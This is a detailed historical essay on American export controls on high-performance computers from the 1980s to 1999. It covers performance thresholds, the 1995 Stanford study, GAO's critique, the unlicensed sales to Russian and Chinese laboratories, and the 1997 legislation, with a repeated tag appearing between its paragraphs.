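The United States and Japan dominated the market for the fastest computers. They had cooperated since 1984 to keep supercomputers from countries that were trying to build nuclear weapons, according to *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an article by the Wisconsin Project, which favored strict controls. Unlike CoCom's controls, this arrangement also affected countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It needed the agreement of only two governments, whereas a control on PCs would have needed the help of every country where one of Mosbacher's 70 vendors did business.

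By 1990 the United States defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations per second (100 megaflops). Floating-point arithmetic handles very large and very small numbers and is the usual kind in scientific work. For comparison, the Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 megaflops.

*U.S. Supercomputer Makers Challenge Export Proposal* (Markoff, 1990) describes the Commerce Department's February 1990 proposal to replace one level with three. Exporters would need a license for machines above 100 megaflops. Security requirements would begin at 150 megaflops for most countries and at 300 for 23 allies. Warsaw Pact countries could not buy supercomputers.

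Manufacturers complained that the levels were already out of date. An IBM executive said that a 100-megaflop definition would classify most of the company's large commercial computers as supercomputers, and others expected some desktop computers to pass that level by the end of the year. The National Academies' panel expected this in 1991 and warned that the number of sites to police would rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could handle.

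The American Electronics Association, an industry group, suggested a threshold that would rise automatically. Officials would average the peak speeds of the two fastest computers on the market. Western industrial countries would need a security plan for any machine above 25 percent of that average, and other countries for any machine above 10 percent. If the two fastest computers reached 3,000 and 5,000 megaflops, the average would be 4,000 and the thresholds would be 1,000 and 400 megaflops. Goodman's committee had made a similar proposal in 1988, to control some fixed percentage of the most powerful machines.

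A moving threshold would have avoided a new negotiation every few years. But the association's version is tied to the speed of the fastest computers instead of the lower bound of controllability. If desktop machines improve faster than supercomputers, they will eventually pass 10 percent of the top speed, and the threshold will be too low again. A threshold that rises automatically may also rise past the minimum performance required for a task officials still want to deny.

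The US government kept using a fixed performance threshold. In June 1991 it concluded talks with Japan in which the two countries defined supercomputers as machines above 195 MTOPS. Each would consult the other before selling one to a country that posed a security or proliferation concern. The White House (1991) hoped that European countries with new supercomputer makers would cooperate too.

### What a buyer had to accept

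The security conditions were meant to prevent what the National Academies' panel called "diversion-in-place", in which a computer stays where it is but is used for forbidden work. Officials had feared this with Intourist's standby machine. The panel noted that the conditions applied everywhere except the United States, Canada and Japan, so even Britain and West Germany had to comply. It thought the danger of diversion in CoCom countries was exaggerated and wanted to drop the conditions there.

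Goodman and colleagues list the conditions that applied at 195 MTOPS and above. Nationals of restricted countries could not go near the machine. The operators had to control who got a password and decide in advance which programs could run. The computer could not have remote terminals or a network connection. Staff had to record how each program behaved and inspect the usage logs every day.

These conditions were workable for supercomputers because there were so few of them. Cray Research, the leading American maker, had about 300 of its main models installed worldwide, plus nearly 100 of a smaller one. Intel had shipped 300 to 400 of its parallel machines.

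The same conditions would make little sense for a workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers and scientists. A workstation without a network connection loses much of its value, and a company with 200 of them cannot employ someone to read 200 logs every day. Manufacturers were selling about 500,000 workstations a year, and American companies had set up factories abroad. Hewlett-Packard had built a workstation factory in Shanghai, and Silicon Graphics was about to have one of its models made in China.

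Many workstations would have failed some of the panel's tests for a commodity. IBM's RS/6000, for example, had an installed base approaching 100,000, far short of the million in the 1991 test. Goodman and colleagues still considered it hard to control, and in their later paper they recommended greatly reducing controls on any technology once 100,000 units had been sold. This lower figure suggests that the 1991 test had been too strict.

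Their account also shows that a product that is hard to control can still be hard for a particular country to get. Few Russian organizations could afford workstations that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and repairs were difficult. But India seemed to have little trouble buying them.

### From 195 to 1,500 MTOPS

By the summer of 1993, computer companies were preparing to mass-produce machines with Intel's first Pentium chip and Digital Equipment's Alpha chip. According to a Washington Monthly article that strongly opposed the controls, these machines would reach up to about 200 MTOPS, 16 times the level that required a license. This was also just above the supercomputer threshold of 195 MTOPS, so the fastest new desktop computers would legally be supercomputers and subject to the same conditions. In August the government raised the license-free level to 67 MTOPS, according to the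 same article, and then considered raising it to 110.

The manufacturers wanted far more. Thirteen chief executives had formed a lobbying group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, which sent them to Washington over six weeks. Its lobbyist warned that companies would ship tens of thousands of advanced computers before the end of the year and that license applications would overwhelm the Commerce Department. The chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the matter with President Clinton at a lunch, and Clinton then told his staff to be bolder.

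On September 29 the administration announced that exporters could ship computers up to 194 MTOPS without a license and that it would ask CoCom to raise that limit to 500. It would also raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. HPC Select News, a trade publication, reported that the license-free and supercomputer levels were exactly what the industry had asked for, so they are poor evidence of what the government thought a foreign military could do with 500 or 2,000 MTOPS. The commercial benefits may have been exaggerated. The trade press reported that the changes would immediately free $24 billion of exports from licensing, but the Washington Monthly put all overseas computer sales in 1992 at $30 billion and said only that more than a third of them required licenses.

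The United States could not change the definition of a supercomputer without negotiating with Japan, which would agree only to 1,500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration used that figure in *Computers* (1994), the rule that took effect on February 24, 1994, and added that the United States was still seeking 2,000. Some later accounts mistakenly give the new threshold as 2,000, which was announced but not adopted in the rule. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* dates the 1,500 definition to December 1993, which may be when the two governments agreed on it.

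The two figures were not far apart in hardware terms. Under the CTP formula, ten 200-MTOPS processors that share a memory come to 200 + 9 × 0.75 × 200, or 1,550 MTOPS, and thirteen come to exactly 2,000. Sun Microsystems had introduced a machine in 1992 that could hold up to 20 processors, although its processors were slower than the new Alpha.

CoCom also agreed to less than the United States had wanted. The new license-free level for most of the world, including China and Russia, was 260 MTOPS instead of 500. Friendlier countries could receive computers up to 1,000 MTOPS, or 500 if they were on a list of nuclear proliferation concerns. The rule also released earlier buyers from their license conditions if their computers no longer needed a license.

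The table lists the decade's main thresholds alongside ordinary machines of about the same performance. Computers "under" a threshold were not subject to that control.

| Date | Threshold | Ordinary machine near it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | License needed from PDR 2, or above 1.15 million bits of memory | Apple II, under; IBM PC (5.2), over |
| January 1985 | Any CoCom member can veto a sale above PDR 48 | Some IBM 4300 mainframes, under |
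| September 1987 | License needed above PDR 6.5 | IBM PC and XT (5.2), under |
| August 1989 | License needed for PCs above the 286 class | IBM PS/2 Model 50, under; 386 PCs, over |
| February 1990 | Supercomputer above 100 megaflops | Fastest desktop computers, expected to pass it within about a year |
| May 1990 (US proposal) | License needed above PDR 275 | Most off-the-shelf PCs, under |
| June 1991 | Supercomputer from 195 MTOPS | Fastest new desktop computers of 1993 (about 200), over |
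| In force by January 1993 | License needed above 12.5 MTOPS | 486 PC at 33 megahertz, at the limit |
| February 1994 | License needed above 260 MTOPS for most of the world | Fastest new desktop computers of 1993 (about 200), under |
| February 1994 | Supercomputer from 1,500 MTOPS | Ten such processors sharing a memory (1,550), over |

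## The 1995 thresholds and the study behind them

Until 1995, governments mostly set computer thresholds by bargaining. The supercomputer threshold of 1,500 MTOPS, for example, was the highest Japan would accept. A group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a review of the arrangement early in 1995, ahead of new talks with Japan due that year. The Stanford study was part of that review, and Goodman and colleagues had about three months to test their three premises against the computers on the market and derive a threshold from the results.

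### Computers that vendors could not keep track of

To find the lower bound of controllability, the authors looked for the most powerful computer whose spread nobody could control. They judged machines by their size and age, how many were in use, who sold them, how easily owners could upgrade them and what the smallest version cost. Price mattered because many universities and company departments could spend up to about half a million dollars on their own authority, so a machine below that price had far more potential buyers.

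Ease of upgrading affected the study's result most. Workstation makers had begun to sell machines in which several processors shared one memory. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could order a small version below the threshold and add processors later without the vendor's help. To upgrade most of these machines, the owner switched the computer off, plugged in new boards and restarted it. Cray's CS6400 could keep running during the upgrade. According to the study, the CS6400 and Silicon Graphics' Challenge series were the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995.

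"Uncontrollable" is a strong word for these machines, because both companies were confident that they still knew where nearly all of them were. However, they couldn't know how many processors each one now contained.

The authors also assumed that a new model becomes uncontrollable after about two years, once enough units have sold and a second-hand market has developed. This made short forecasts fairly easy, since the uncontrollable computers of 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. The lower bound came to about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. In their summary they gave rounder figures of 4,000–5,000 in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. The last figure is the least certain because it depended on computers that were not yet on sale.

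Two years may have been too long, because workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in that time. The authors conceded that some models might be uncontrollable after one year, in which case a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would already be going out of date in 1996.

The study left clusters of workstations out when calculating the lower bound, although it considered most clusters impossible to control. The networks connecting workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. In one test, 16 IBM workstations, each rated at roughly 40 MTOPS, ran a weather model together. Their ratings add up to 640 MTOPS, but they took four times as long as a single-processor Cray rated at 500. But a cluster could do much better on work that splits into independent pieces, so the lower bound was too low for those tasks.

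### What the military tasks required

For the upper bound, the authors needed to know the minimum computing power that important military tasks required. They reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, mostly through databases the department kept for planning its purchases. These databases recorded which computers people were using and which ones they wanted next, but not the minimum they needed. The authors had time to interview people about that minimum for only a small fraction of the applications. They admitted that the answers could be subjective, because people who always want a faster computer seldom think about the slowest one they could tolerate.

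More than two-thirds of the research and design applications could run on computers below the lower bound, and many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Some of the figures were probably for the computers in use rather than the minimum required, and if so, the real share was higher.

Above the lower bound, the requirements fell into two groups. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included the development of underwater sound sensors, the processing of radar images, and a shipboard infrared system for spotting missiles that skim the sea. The infrared system's developers expected the finished version to use about 13,000 MTOPS but thought 7,400 might just be enough.

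The other group began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather model with a resolution of 120 kilometers. Battlefield forecasts, with a resolution of 45 kilometers, required more than 10,000 MTOPS.

The difference between the computer used and the computer needed is clearest in the design of military aircraft.

| Aircraft | Computer used (MTOPS) | Estimated minimum (MTOPS) |
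|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for the bomber that became the B-2 | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate for the planned Joint Advanced Strike Technology aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |

The F-22's designers used a Cray Y-MP, but they could probably have managed with an IBM 3090 mainframe about a fifth as powerful. At 189 MTOPS, the IBM would not have counted as a supercomputer under the 1991 definition. The Cray was cheaper overall because slower calculations would have left expensive engineers and facilities idle for longer. A country with lower wages or more patience might choose the slower machine. The 1995 study also described advanced composite materials as a bigger obstacle than computing for a country that wanted a stealth aircraft.

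These estimates are rough. The study says that engineers designed the F-117A on an IBM 3090 between 1978 and 1980, but IBM did not introduce the 3090 until 1985, so either the model or the dates must be wrong. Its account of the F-22 also seems inconsistent. It suggests that the IBM would probably have been enough, but then says that less capable equipment could not have run the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. Perhaps the study counts the IBM as a high-performance computer for this purpose, but it doesn't say.

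### The weaker case for nuclear weapons and codebreaking

The authors concluded that nuclear weapons and codebreaking, the main reasons for the controls during the Cold War, could no longer justify a threshold.

The study behind the 1995 thresholds said the common belief that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power "is not and never was true", citing a 1990 report by Jack Worlton, *Some Myths About High Performance Computers*. A personal computer was enough for a basic design. According to an Energy Department paper also cited in the study, a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" simulations if it did nothing else.

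More advanced weapons required at least 1,500 MTOPS, still far below the lower bound. They also required test data, and without it no computer of the time was likely to be enough. So controls on faster machines could still slow an established nuclear program, but could do very little to stop a country from building its first bomb.

Codebreaking was a weak case for a different reason. When a codebreaker tries every possible key, many ordinary computers can do the job of one fast one, because each can test its own share of the keys without exchanging results with the others.

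That left conventional weapons and the computers that armed forces use in operations. Some of these applications needed a lot of computing power, and a ship or aircraft often has no room for a cluster. But the authors were not sure that these applications justified export controls as strongly as nuclear weapons, codebreaking and submarine detection had during the Cold War.

### From the study to the four tiers

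The study set out four ranges for a new threshold. A threshold between 4,200 and 5,000 MTOPS would control everything that could be controlled, but it would soon be obsolete. Raising it to 7,000 would give up control of very few further applications and would probably keep it valid through 1996. A threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 would also give up control of sensor and radar work, for little commercial gain. One between 10,000 and 15,000 would add weather forecasting and other important tasks to the applications given up, a loss the study described as significant and, for the time being, unnecessary. The analysis therefore favored a threshold of about 7,000, though the study left the choice to the government.

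President Clinton announced the new policy on October 6, 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect on January 25. The study by Goodman and colleagues supplied much of the basis for the policy, according to the book's page at Georgia Tech. The study came out in November, after the announcement, so officials must have worked from its findings before publication.

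The new rules replaced a single supercomputer threshold with different thresholds for four tiers of countries. Each tier represented a level of security and proliferation risk, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1999). The table follows *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
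|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, with refusal likely |

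Officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programs, membership in nonproliferation agreements, export controls, relations with the United States and licensing history, and any United Nations sanctions against it.

Two of the levels closely matched the study. The civilian level for Tier 3 was at the bottom of the first group of military tasks, and the level for Tier 2 was at the bottom of the second. But the military level for Tier 3, 2,000 MTOPS, was less than half the study's lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. It may have come from the Clinton administration's 1993 proposal for a supercomputer threshold, which used the same figure.

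One possible defense of the 2,000 level is the study's suggestion that a low threshold might still be useful as a trigger for closer investigation of individual sales. A Chinese weapons laboratory might be able to get a 3,000-MTOPS computer through a dealer, but the license requirement would at least make it do so covertly and without the manufacturer's support. The requirement has this effect only if the exporter recognizes the laboratory as a military buyer. Under the 1996 rules, exporters made this judgment themselves, and some government and industry officials thought exporters lacked the information to make it in China.

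The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. Over the same period, exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the 1997 count included only machines of at least 2,000 MTOPS, while the 1995 count started at 1,500. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change. Better and cheaper machines would presumably have increased sales anyway. From January 1996 to September 1997, Tier 1 countries bought 72 percent of the exported machines, and Tier 3 countries bought 220, or about 6 percent.

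### The General Accounting Office's criticism

GAO had two main criticisms of the study. One was that the authors had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They said the cost of tracking such machines was no longer tolerable but had not calculated it, and their criteria, including the number of installations at which tracking became difficult, were vague.

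GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to Tier 3 countries, and one German company reported several. Japan and Germany had controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

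This is a reasonable objection to the claim that such computers were available everywhere, but it doesn't answer the study's main argument, which was about American computers changing hands after the first sale. Some of GAO's own findings support that argument. One company sold to firms abroad that resold its computers to buyers the company could not name. Another reported "resale" as the purpose of several machines. Foreign officials said they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers exported without a license, and every machine sent to Tier 1 was exported that way. A third company, however, required its dealers by contract to identify the final customer, so tracking was possible, at least in principle, for a company willing to insist on it.

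Government agencies had no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American computer in violation of the rules. But their inspections normally confirmed only that a machine was still where it should be, so they might well have missed added processors. GAO recommended that the government consider assessing each computer at the highest performance it could reach, or having manufacturers modify machines for Tier 3 so that nobody could upgrade them. In a 1998 follow-up study, Goodman and his coauthors noted that the first measure would remove the concern about undetected upgrades.

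GAO's other criticism was that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with faster computers, although this was part of its assignment. The study includes a table of selected countries' abilities, but only as a general indication. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department had not made a threat assessment either, because nobody had asked it to.

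An Energy Department study of June 1998 shows what such an assessment could have added. It found that faster computers would help China's nuclear program most, particularly under a test ban. It also found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had gathered data from nuclear tests that May. This fits the Stanford study's conclusion that test data matters more than speed. It also means that the 1996 rules had lifted controls on computers of some value to weapons designers, at least for buyers who passed as civilian. A stricter rule might not have kept those computers from weapons designers, however, since the whole range was below the lower bound.

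The Commerce Department replied that the old policy had been "a relic of the Cold War". It argued that markets had become so porous that the number of foreign suppliers was no longer a good guide to what a country could get. It added that many military tasks ran satisfactorily on computers whose export could not be controlled, and that a fast computer alone would not improve a country's weapons industry. GAO asked for the research behind these claims, but the department could cite only the Stanford study. GAO also pointed out that the department had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls should be set above the level of foreign availability.

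The Defense Department said it had considered the security risks in 1995 and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO reviewed the four sources that officials named and found that the Stanford study was the only one they cited consistently. But GAO could not settle the matter because the National Security Council refused to show it the analyses behind the final decision.

### The authors' own doubts

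Goodman and colleagues were less confident about the policy's future than officials who relied on their work. They suspected that most military applications could already run on computers whose export couldn't be controlled, or would be able to by 2000, but they called this a conjecture because they had not had time for a full review. They suspected this partly because the American military was turning to ordinary commercial machines to save money. Once an American laboratory does a job on a workstation that anyone can buy, export controls can't stop a foreign laboratory from doing the same computing.

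Some important tasks hardly depended on fast computers. During the Gulf War, the American military ran most of its communications network on Sun workstations of about 21 and 53 MTOPS. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but efficient by the time of the ground attack in February 1991, and the improvement came entirely from software. The study warned that the government "should not delude itself" that its controls were holding back such applications.

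They expected a few tasks to remain out of reach for longer. One submarine design project used a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS for calculations that took 10 to 20 hours each and had to be repeated at least 2,000 times. Even at 10 hours each, that is more than two years of computing, and the work did not divide well among smaller machines.

The authors therefore wanted the government to keep a list of tasks that still required controllable computers and remove each task once ordinary machines could do it at a comparable cost. They also wanted it to review both bounds at least once a year. According to the study's forecast, the lower bound had passed the civilian level for Tier 3 by 1997, but the government did not raise the 1996 levels until 1999.

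## American computers in Russian and Chinese laboratories, and the law of 1997

Under the 1996 rules, an American company needed a license to sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese missile laboratory but not to a Chinese weather office, and the company itself decided which kind of buyer it had. Within fourteen months of the rules taking effect, American computers had reached Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute without a license.

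### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

In late 1996 the Clinton administration turned down requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, announced that his laboratories had American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics had shipped four of them the previous September to Chelyabinsk-70, which designs nuclear warheads. Mikhailov boasted that the machines were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia (quoted in Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

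Press reports rated the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, but each needed extra processors to reach roughly that speed. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, two came with four processors and two with eight, and Silicon Graphics shipped upgrades in January. GAO estimated that the four machines could reach 9,000 MTOPS as a cluster, or possibly 14,000. Their speed mattered less in law than their buyer, because a separate rule required a license for a computer of any speed if the exporter knew it would be used in nuclear weapons work.

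The company had sold the machines through a distributor in Moscow. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the laboratory had promised to use them to model the atmosphere and radioactive pollution and to study nuclear power plant safety. A vice president said the company had not known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site, which is hard to reconcile with those uses. A 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". The chief executive admitted that his staff had not asked the right questions.

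Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges. It paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's renamed export control office. The bureau also imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports to Russia, but suspended it on condition that the company commit no further violations there.

### IBM and Arzamas-16

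IBM's Moscow subsidiary knew its customer was Arzamas-16, Russia's other main weapons laboratory. According to the Justice Department's account in the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), the subsidiary started negotiating with an agent for the laboratory in early 1995. IBM applied for an American license in February 1996. It also needed a German license because it planned to ship the computer from Germany, but the German government refused in May.

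That same month the subsidiary began talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the agent, about a network of IBM workstations joined by a high-speed switch. The subsidiary also arranged for laboratory staff to inspect a similar network in Japan. In September it sold Ofort 16 workstations and related equipment for about $1.5 million, and in October a truck took them from the Netherlands to Arzamas-16. Later that month the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the original license. An IBM employee helped install the machines in November, and Ofort ordered a seventeenth, for about $600,000.

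Miller (1998) reports in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the machines were for oil field research. An American official told him that the subsidiary had hidden the sales because it had failed to get a license. This fits the dates only if the official meant the German refusal, since the first 16 machines had arrived before Washington answered. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid $8.5 million in criminal fines and $171,000 in civil penalties, about four times what it had earned from the sales.

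Getting the computers back was harder. Russian officials claimed that the United States had promised them access to such machines in return for signing the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, according to Physics Today (1998). After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move 16 of the computers to a civilian computing center in Sarov, the same town as the weapons laboratory.

The defense analyst John Pike told Miller that the IBM machines were powerful but nowhere near the best supercomputers. Russia could still benefit from them because it had data from real nuclear tests.

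### Sales to China

In April 1997 William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress that China had 47 American supercomputers. One was a Silicon Graphics machine with 32 processors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* said that the academy contributed to China's long-range missiles and that the machine was about twice as powerful as the one sold to Russia. If that comparison was with a fully expanded machine, the academy's computer ran at nearly 9,000 MTOPS, which would have exceeded the limit even for a civilian buyer. But the academy also does much civilian research, and the Chinese government said it had bought American computers for work such as weather forecasting and earthquake research. When the Bureau of Industry and Security settled with Silicon Graphics, its charges concerning China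 were about missing reports, and the illegal exports it listed were to Russia and Israel.

By June 1997 there were reports that China had hundreds of computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Buyers had supposedly ordered them at about 1,900 MTOPS and then added processors. The Stanford study had predicted such upgrades, but the agencies GAO questioned knew of no illegal ones.

The best-documented Chinese case involved a 14-processor Sun Microsystems server. The Cox committee, a select committee of the US House of Representatives, traced its path. In December 1996, Sun's reseller in Hong Kong sold it to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, it was resold to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which received it in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that Changsha was an educational institute, but FreightWaves, a trade publication, describes it as a military center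 for missile and rocket research.

When the American embassy asked, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It then said the institute did not exist, that the real buyer was a company belonging to the state commission for defense industry, and that Sun had known about that company's military connections. Sun got the server back in November 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration later accused Sun's Hong Kong subsidiary of conspiring with the reseller, so it evidently did not think the reseller had simply fooled Sun. In 2003 Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle charges over this sale and others, including one to the Egyptian army, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003). The reseller paid $22,000.

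### Why nobody stopped the sales

Before 1996 a company needed a license to export a supercomputer anywhere except Japan, so an unlicensed shipment was proof of a violation. Under the new rules, most shipments needed no license. To prove a violation, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer did military or weapons work.

This gave companies a reason not to look closely. Hewlett-Packard lost its sale after asking for permission, while Silicon Graphics sold its computers without asking. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, called the arrangement a "dishonor system" and said the government might never have learned of the Russian sales if Mikhailov had not bragged about them. The government could have refused these sales, since the buyers were well-known laboratories and the sellers were large American companies. The Russian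 cases are therefore poor evidence that computers of this speed were uncontrollable, even though the Stanford study had classed them that way.

Checks after delivery might have caught what the exporters missed, but China had resisted them since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to allow some. According to the Cox committee, American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out the checks, and American officials could attend only by invitation. China would also allow checks only within six months of a computer's arrival. A Commerce official maintained that the embassy's commercial attaché did attend.

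The agreement excluded every computer that had arrived before it took effect. It also excluded later unlicensed sales to civilian buyers, which were the sales that worried Congress. By mid-November 1998 the two governments had completed one check and had another pending. A check could not show what a computer was doing unless someone examined its internal records, and the inspectors had no special computer training.

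### Section 1211

Congress responded before China did. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, added new controls to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. President Clinton's national security adviser threatened a veto, but the White House backed down and Clinton signed the act on November 18, 1997. Section 1211 and the sections after it imposed these requirements:

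- An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country.
- The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license.
- The Commerce Department had to check the use of every such computer after shipment, or explain why it had not.
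- The president could raise the 2,000 level only after justifying the increase in a report to Congress and waiting 180 days.

The law thus made the government responsible again for judging the buyer. It also required the president to give 120 days' notice before moving a country out of Tier 3.

The Commerce Department asked exporters to report on each computer's use within 30 days of shipment, according to its *Commerce Dept. Press Release on Computer Exports Rule* (1998). An earlier draft would have had the foreign buyers fill in the reports. Milhollin said the draft treated supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods", and a computer executive called it "wacko" to impose American paperwork on foreign companies.

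The ten-day review had weaknesses too. A Defense Department study of November 1998, cited by the Cox committee, found that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A foreign buyer could also have the notice filed by an American company that might know nothing about the computer's real use. Or the buyer could purchase a machine below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors rated below 2,000 each without a second notice.

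Both sides underestimated the number of notices. Reinsch had testified in April 1997 that companies were exporting about two such computers a week, and the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* used his figure to dismiss the administration's warning of a "bureaucratic logjam". In the first nine months of 1998, exporters gave notice of 434 computers for China alone, or about 11 a week, though one notice may have covered several machines.

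The follow-up checks also piled up. Reinsch had complained that the law required them "in perpetuity", and McLoughlin and Fergusson report a backlog of about 700 in January 2002. By then, some of the computers waiting for inspection were too slow to need a license.

### What a wait of 180 days means

The Stanford study's forecasts for 1996 and 1997 imply that the speed of the best uncontrollable computer was doubling about every 18 months, or 548 days. At that pace, speed grows by a factor of 2^(180/548), or about 1.26, in 180 days.

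Suppose the president reports that computers of 10,000 MTOPS have become uncontrollable and sets the new level there. By the time it takes effect, the fastest uncontrollable computers run at about 12,600 MTOPS, so the level is already too low. To keep it high enough for another year, he would have to set it at almost 20,000 from the start, which would mean asking Congress to decontrol computers about twice as fast as any he could show to be uncontrollable.

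Desktop computers may have been improving even faster. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* put desktops with Intel's Pentium III, the current model in mid-1999, at about 1,300 MTOPS and reported that Intel expected to release chips above 5,000 the next year. If that took twelve months, desktop speeds would double about every six months, and a level set at the speed of the newest desktops would be only half their speed when it took effect. Intel's forecast was probably optimistic, since most new desktops in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, but those computers would still have needed advance notice under the original level.

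The wait did not apply to every threshold. In July 1999 the administration raised the license level for civilian buyers in Tier 3, but the levels for military buyers and for advance notice did not rise until February 2000. In the meantime exporters still had to give notice of civilian sales above 2,000 MTOPS.

The delay did give Congress time to examine the president's reasons, and it had cause to do so because GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that his July 1999 report did not fully meet the law's requirements. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. With speeds doubling every 18 months, computers get about 8 percent faster during that wait, down from 26 percent during the earlier one.

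### The case for and against tighter controls

Industry mainly argued that a buyer refused by an American company would get the same machine from a foreign one. Delay alone could also lose a sale. A Sun executive told Congress in 1994 that his company's products stayed on the market for an average of 18 months, so a 180-day wait could take up a third of a model's sales life.

Supporters of tighter controls answered that the United States had promised, in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and that a competitor's willingness to sell did not cancel the promise. This argument applied more clearly to India or Pakistan than to Russia and China, which the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Supporters also argued that other suppliers might eventually follow an American example. In 1978 the United States began to require international inspections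 as a condition of its nuclear exports, and European and Russian suppliers adopted the policy 12 years later. That precedent is less encouraging for computers, because a computer worth controlling today will be ordinary long before 12 years have passed.

Industry's argument about foreign suppliers was weak for the machines in dispute, at least in 1997. Johnston notes that only the United States and Japan made computers above 2,000 MTOPS. He thought the ten-day review was a reasonable compromise because it gave officials some time to look at a buyer without crippling exporters.

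### What the Cox committee claimed

The House set up the Cox committee in 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed technology to China, but its report, released in May 1999, also covered computers. The committee said China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. That is an upper estimate, because it includes 434 computers that exporters said they intended to ship in 1998 and 23 from licenses approved between 1994 and 1998, some of which may have been for earlier sales.

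The committee's most serious claim was that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help Chinese designers use stolen American warhead designs without further tests. China had test data for some of its advanced weapons but perhaps not for others, and under a test ban it would have to fill any gaps with simulation.

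The committee offered little evidence of actual use. It wrote in the summary of its report that China "has been using" the computers for nuclear weapons, but in the body only that China is "almost certain to use" American ones. It also conceded that information about China's military uses of computers was limited and that the value of machines in the 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS range was unclear. The committee had repeated GAO's complaint that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence, but much the same complaint applies to its own claim about weapons.

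According to the committee's technical figures, China would need a full three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion to assess a new warhead without testing it, and such a simulation required at least a million MTOPS. The fastest American computers exported to China ran at about 10,000 MTOPS, and roughly three-quarters of the exported machines were below 4,000. These computers could run two-dimensional simulations, which can help with smaller changes to a tested design but always leave some uncertainty.

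McLoughlin and Fergusson call the report important but controversial. In its response, the Clinton administration agreed that computers sold to China should serve commercial purposes and that American officials needed to be able to visit them. But it said that no country would accept unannounced inspections, and that visiting every site regardless of the buyer's business would be wasteful.

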